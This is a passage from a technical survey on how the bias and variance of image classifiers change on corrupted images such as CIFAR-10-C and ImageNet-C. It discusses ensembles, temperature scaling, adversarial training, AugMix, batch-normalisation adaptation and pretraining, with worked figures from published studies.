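With squared loss, averaging ten networks removes 90 percent of the variance that comes from their random seeds. We can therefore estimate this variance by dividing the median reductions by 0.9. Theıresult is about 0.14 on CIFAR-10, a third of the risk, and about 0.07 on ImageNet, a tenth of the risk. The CIFAR-10 figure is within the range shown in Yang and colleagues' plots of variance on corrupted images.

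These are shares of the risk, not of the corruption gap, which can't be calculated because the tables include no score on clean images. The tables do show how much risk the harsher corruptions add. From the lower to the upper quartile, the risk of a single CIFAR-10 network rises by 0.504 and that of an ensemble by 0.407, so averaging removes about 19 percent of the rise. On ImageNet the rises are 0.361 and 0.332, so averaging removes about 8 percent. An infinitely large ensemble would remove about 21 percent on CIFAR-10 and 9 percent on ImageNet. These figures are rough because the quartiles may fall on different corruptions for single networks and ensembles, but they are far from what the variance view predicts.

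The ten networks were trained on the same images, so some of the remaining rise could be variance between training samples. For variance to account for half of the rise on CIFAR-10, variance between training samples would have to grow more than variance between the ten networks does. On ImageNet, it would have to grow more than four times as much. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on clean images, variance between training samples was only about an eighth as large as variance between networks trained on the same images. It could be larger on corrupted images, but probably not large enough for variance to account for half of the rise.

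The calculation is less informative about mild corruptions. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, variance makes up more than a third of the risk, so it may account for a larger share of the increase in risk from clean to slightly corrupted images.

Temperature scaling can give a single network some of the ensemble's benefit. It divides the network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on clean validation images, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the upper-quartile Brier score from 0.747 to 0.670, which is 44 percent of the ensemble's reduction. Part of what averaging removes on badly corrupted images therefore seems to be overconfidence.

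Ovadia and colleagues also varied ensemble size under Gaussian blur. Performance kept improving up to 50 networks, but most of the gain came from the first five, as the formula for averaging predicts.

### Averaging under cross-entropy

Ensembles look more effective when measured by cross-entropy. In Ovadia and colleagues' tables, ensembling lowers the median loss from 1.120 to 0.653 on CIFAR-10 (42 percent) and from 2.912 to 2.446 on ImageNet (16 percent). These reductions may not come entirely from lower variance, because averaging probabilities can also change the bias under this loss.

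Gupta and colleagues show that an ensemble's effect on bias depends on what it averages. If it averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1, its bias equals that of a single network. If it averages the probabilities themselves, as most ensembles do, the bias can go up or down, although the total loss cannot rise.

The example is again an image with two possible classes, and each network gives the correct class a probability of either 0.999 or 0.001. The table shows calculated cross-entropy losses for two cases. A very large ensemble gives practically the same output every time, so its whole loss is bias.

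| Share of networks favouring the correct class | Loss of one network | Bias of one network | Large ensemble, averaging log-probabilities | Large ensemble, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.15 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 2.76 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Averaging the networks' probabilities lowers the bias on images that most networks get wrong and raises it on images that most get right. In the first case, the minority's confident correct answers increase the average probability of the correct class. Most networks should be wrong on more of the corrupted images than the clean ones, so averaging may remove more bias on corrupted images.

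Gupta and colleagues tested both rules on clean images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using WideResNets with 28 layers. As the ensembles grew, the bias fell when they averaged probabilities and stayed roughly constant when they averaged their logarithms. The variance fell by similar amounts under both rules, and by much more than the bias did. An ensemble's gain in cross-entropy therefore doesn't directly measure the size of the variance. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, so it tests the variance view better.

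An ensemble can also lower bias by mixing different kinds of network. Besides the mixed depths described earlier, Gupta and colleagues combined networks of three widths, and networks trained with different hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of regularisation). Both mixtures had lower bias and higher variance than ensembles whose networks differed only in their random seeds. For mixed widths, the changes in bias and variance roughly cancelled, and the ensemble did no better than one of similar size made only of medium-width networks.

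### Ensembles and equally good single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether ensembles are especially robust. They accept that averaging helps, because the decomposition for squared loss also holds within an ensemble, whose squared error is its members' average squared error minus the variance among them. But they dispute that this variance gives an ensemble an advantage that a single network could not have on shifted images.

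To test whether ensembles are especially robust, one study plotted error on shifted images against error on clean ones, for a large collection of single networks and for ensembles of four. An especially robust ensemble would have lower shifted error than a single network with the same clean error. Instead, ensembles and single networks followed the same trend for error rate, cross-entropy and Brier score, and so did ensembles that mixed different architectures.

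The main results are for natural shifts, such as CINIC-10, a test set with CIFAR-10's classes but photographs from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the results for single networks departed from a linear trend at high corruption severities, but they still overlapped heavily with the results for ensembles.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, image by image. The two had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also improved on largely the same images. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. A larger network evidently fixes many of the errors that averaging fixes, so high variance on an image does not mean that only averaging can help.

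Ovadia and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because single networks with twice as many filters per layer did no better than the originals under medium and severe corruption. But Abe and colleagues compared models with equal clean performance, and doubling the filters may not have been enough to match an ensemble of ten on clean images. The two findings are compatible if extra size helps on corrupted images only when it also helps on clean ones.

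Another result from Abe and colleagues bears on the view that bias and variance rise together. They found that the variance among ensemble members was higher on shifted images. For natural shifts, however, it was nearly the same on clean and shifted images when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, measuring uncertainty as the average of $1-\|f\|^2$. The overall variance rose mainly because the individual networks were uncertain about more of the shifted images.

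This uncertainty term also appears in the difference between squared bias and variance. When networks are less certain, variance tends to rise, and squared bias rises even more unless overconfidence falls. The pattern was less consistent on synthetic corruptions. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, for instance, one DenseNet ensemble had considerably more variance than expected from its members' uncertainty.

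### Adversarial training and both terms on CIFAR-10-C

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about remedies, because they estimated bias and variance separately on CIFAR-10-C, at each severity. They first did this for adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a slightly altered version chosen to raise the network's loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon/255}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

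The inner maximum is reached at the most harmful change $\delta_i$ that alters no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$ of the 255 brightness steps. In practice, a ten-step search approximates this change. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, which are trained on the altered images.

Yu and colleagues trained a 28-layer WideResNet on separate halves of CIFAR-10's training set, with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0 (standard training) to 20. On clean test images, squared bias rose steadily with $\varepsilon$. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the point where the network could no longer fit all the altered training images.

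On the corrupted images, a small $\varepsilon$ lowered both squared bias and variance compared with standard training. As $\varepsilon$ grew further, bias rose, giving a U-shaped curve, while variance fell, rose and fell again. Yu and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the share of the corruption gap that each term lost is not known.

The linear model gives a plausible reason for the initial improvement. In that model, noise raises the total risk in proportion to the expected squared length of the weights. In logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the most harmful change of length $\varepsilon$ turns the loss on one training example into

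$$\log\left(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x+\varepsilon\|\theta\|}\right).$$

The extra $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ penalises long weight vectors, so training should make the model less sensitive to noise. With a large $\varepsilon$, the penalty also suppresses weights that the model needs to recognise the object, which raises bias. The linear model doesn't explain the two dips in the variance, and a deep network may behave differently for other reasons.

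Yu and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained networks on a newer, uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test set. Bias and variance behaved much as they did on the standard test images, except that variance fell at large $\varepsilon$. The benefit of mild adversarial training therefore seems to be specific to corrupted images.

A remedy should lower the risk on corrupted images, not just narrow the corruption gap. Strong adversarial training also raises the error on clean images, so measuring it only by the gap would be misleading here. Suppose it raises the clean risk from 0.10 to 0.30 and leaves the corrupted risk at 0.40. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10, but the predictions on corrupted images have not improved.

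### AugMix and more varied training images

Adversarial training needs a search for every training image. Data augmentation is cheaper, because it distorts the images at random. *AugMix* (2019) introduced the method of that name, which applies simple operations to an image in several random chains and blends the results:

$$x' = \sum_k a_k\,c_k(x), \qquad a_k\ge0, \quad \sum_k a_k=1.$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the output of the $k$th chain and $a_k$ is its weight in the blend. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Blending several chains limits this damage while keeping the distortions varied, and variety matters because networks tend to memorise fixed distortions.

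The full method adds a consistency loss. It gives the network several augmented versions of the same image, and the loss penalises differences between the network's predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predictions from their mean. This resembles a penalty on variance, but it compares one network's predictions for different versions of an image rather than the predictions of different networks.

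Yu and colleagues tested AugMix without the consistency loss, so their results show the effect of the augmented images alone. They varied the strength of the augmentation from 0, which is standard training, to 10. On CIFAR-10-C, squared bias, variance and risk all fell steadily as the strength increased.

The drop in bias with AugMix is direct evidence that training can lower bias on corrupted images. It also shows that some of the measured bias was avoidable, because the test images, and hence the irreducible error, were the same for every network. However, AugMix does not help to decide between the bias and variance views, because it also lowers variance and Yu and colleagues give no figures for the two reductions.

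The benefit of augmentation also depends on the kind of corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites earlier findings that training with Gaussian noise makes a network more robust to that noise but less robust to fog and contrast changes. An average over 15 corruptions could therefore show lower bias even if bias rose under fog. AugMix may be less prone to this problem. In Laugros and colleagues' comparison of four training methods, AugMix was the only one that did not do worse than standard training on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

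### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Changing only a network's batch normalisation statistics, without retraining, can remove some of its error on corrupted images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) did this with a ResNet-50 in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and its mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2 percent.

Batch normalisation keeps the signals inside a network on a standard scale. If $z$ is the output of one filter, the layer computes

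$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the filter's mean and standard deviation. During training, the layer calculates them from the current batch of images. At test time, it normally uses fixed values estimated from the whole training set.

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ computed on clean images are wrong for corrupted ones. Suppose a filter's output has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on clean images, but fog reduces them to 3 and 1. With the old values, a typical foggy image gives $\hat z=(3-5)/2=-1$ instead of 0, and the normalized output varies only half as much as it does on clean images. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on foggy images restores the usual mean and scale. This requires other images with the same corruption, but no labels.

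A handful of images is enough, provided that their statistics are combined with the old ones. For the mean, Schneider and colleagues use

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\hat\mu_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $n$ is the number of corrupted images and $N$ controls how much weight the clean statistics keep. If the corrupted images are independent samples, the expected squared error of this estimate is

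$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2\left(\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{corrupted}}\right)^2 + \frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}^2.$$

The first term is the error from relying on the clean statistics, and the second is the error from having few images. With eight images and a standard deviation of 1, discarding the clean statistics ($N=0$) gives an error of 0.125. Weighting them equally with the statistics of the eight images ($N=8$) reduces the error to 0.04 if the corruption shifts the mean by 0.2, but raises it to 0.28 if the shift is 1. Keeping the clean statistics therefore helps most when the corruption is mild.

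Adapting to one corrupted image lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4 percent, and adapting to eight lowered it to 65.0 percent. The table gives the average accuracy on ImageNet-C, in percent, of ResNet-50s trained in four ways. DeepAugment is another augmentation method.

| Training | No adaptation | Eight images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
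| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

The standard network classifies 76.1 percent of clean images correctly, so its corruption gap is 36.9 points. Full adaptation recovers 11.5 of those points, or 31 percent. AugMix alone adds 9.1 points, and AugMix with adaptation adds 20.6, exactly the sum of the separate gains, so the two apparently correct largely different errors. DeepAugment with adaptation adds 22.0 points, about three less than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that these two correct some of the same errors.

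Correcting the mean and variance of the features recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy, so Schneider and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that changes in these statistics can mostly explain the loss. They base this conclusion partly on a strong correlation between the size of the changes and the error rate, but a severe corruption can distort the statistics a lot and also damage the image in ways that rescaling can't repair.

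Batch normalisation is not the cause of the fragility. ResNet-50s trained with two alternatives to it had mCEs of about 72 percent, which is better than the standard network without adaptation but much worse than the adapted one. The mismatch probably exists in those networks too, but they have no stored normalisation statistics to correct.

Adaptation needs a consistent shift across images. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation lowered the error rate only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. It also gave only a small gain on ObjectNet, where the shift varies from image to image.

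### Whether adaptation lowers bias

An error shared by all the networks is a natural explanation for these gains. Every network trained on clean images stores the statistics of those images, so in every training run the stored statistics are wrong for foggy images. Adaptation lowered mCE for all 25 architectures that Schneider and colleagues tested, typically by around 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, a concurrent paper, reports a similar benefit.

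But the same kind of fault can cause different mistakes in different networks, because each training run learns different filters. A wrong scale might push one network towards "cat" and another towards "truck", and correcting it would then lower the variance as well as the bias. In the two-network example from the beginning, suppose adaptation restores both networks to their clean outputs. If the corruption had misled both, the risk falls from 1.30 to 0.20, entirely because the bias falls. If it had made them disagree, the risk falls from 0.82 to 0.20, and a large part of that reduction is in the variance.

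The published accuracies imply that full adaptation lowered ResNet-50's risk by 0.23, since the risk is twice the error rate when class predictions are one-hot vectors. Variance could account for most of this drop only if disagreement between independently trained networks fell by more than 11.5 percentage points, and for all of it only if disagreement fell by 23 points. Schneider and colleagues did not report disagreement, but anyone with two independently trained ResNet-50s could measure it before and after adaptation.

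### Pretraining and later adaptation methods

Pretraining on a very large image collection can make this correction unnecessary. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone with versions first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The figures are mCEs in percent.

| Network | Pretraining | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | None | 66.6 | 56.7 |
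| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d (larger) | Instagram | 45.7 | 47.3 |

For the smaller network, pretraining lowered the mCE more than adaptation did, and adaptation after pretraining lowered it very little further. For the larger network, adaptation slightly raised the mCE. Pretraining therefore seems to correct the mismatch in the statistics and some other errors. Some of the Instagram photographs, like other web images, probably already had similar damage.

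Neither comparison measures bias. Yu and colleagues measured it for pretrained networks, but only on clean and adversarially altered images. With adversarial training at $\varepsilon=8$, pretraining mainly lowered bias, whereas adding unlabelled training images lowered both bias and variance on clean images. The networks in each pair probably started from the same pretrained weights, which would have inflated the estimated bias. The fall in bias is therefore probably real, but the estimate may miss differences between separate pretraining runs. It is still uncertain whether the same holds for noise or fog.

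D'Amour and colleagues' ObjectNet figures suggest that pretraining can lower both squared bias and variance under a natural shift. The pretrained BiT model's squared bias, based on class predictions, is roughly 0.71, about a quarter lower than ResNet-50's. Its variance, calculated the same way, is roughly 0.25, about half of ResNet-50's. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because BiT is also the larger model and all its networks came from one pretrained checkpoint, which moves some of their variance into bias.

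Adaptation can still help some large pretrained models. CLIP's gains on both benchmarks in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) show that pretraining on web images had left errors that the model could correct without new labels. Like the batch-normalisation results, these are gains in accuracy, so they don't show whether adaptation reduced bias or variance. Measuring the two separately for CLIP would require several separately pretrained models.
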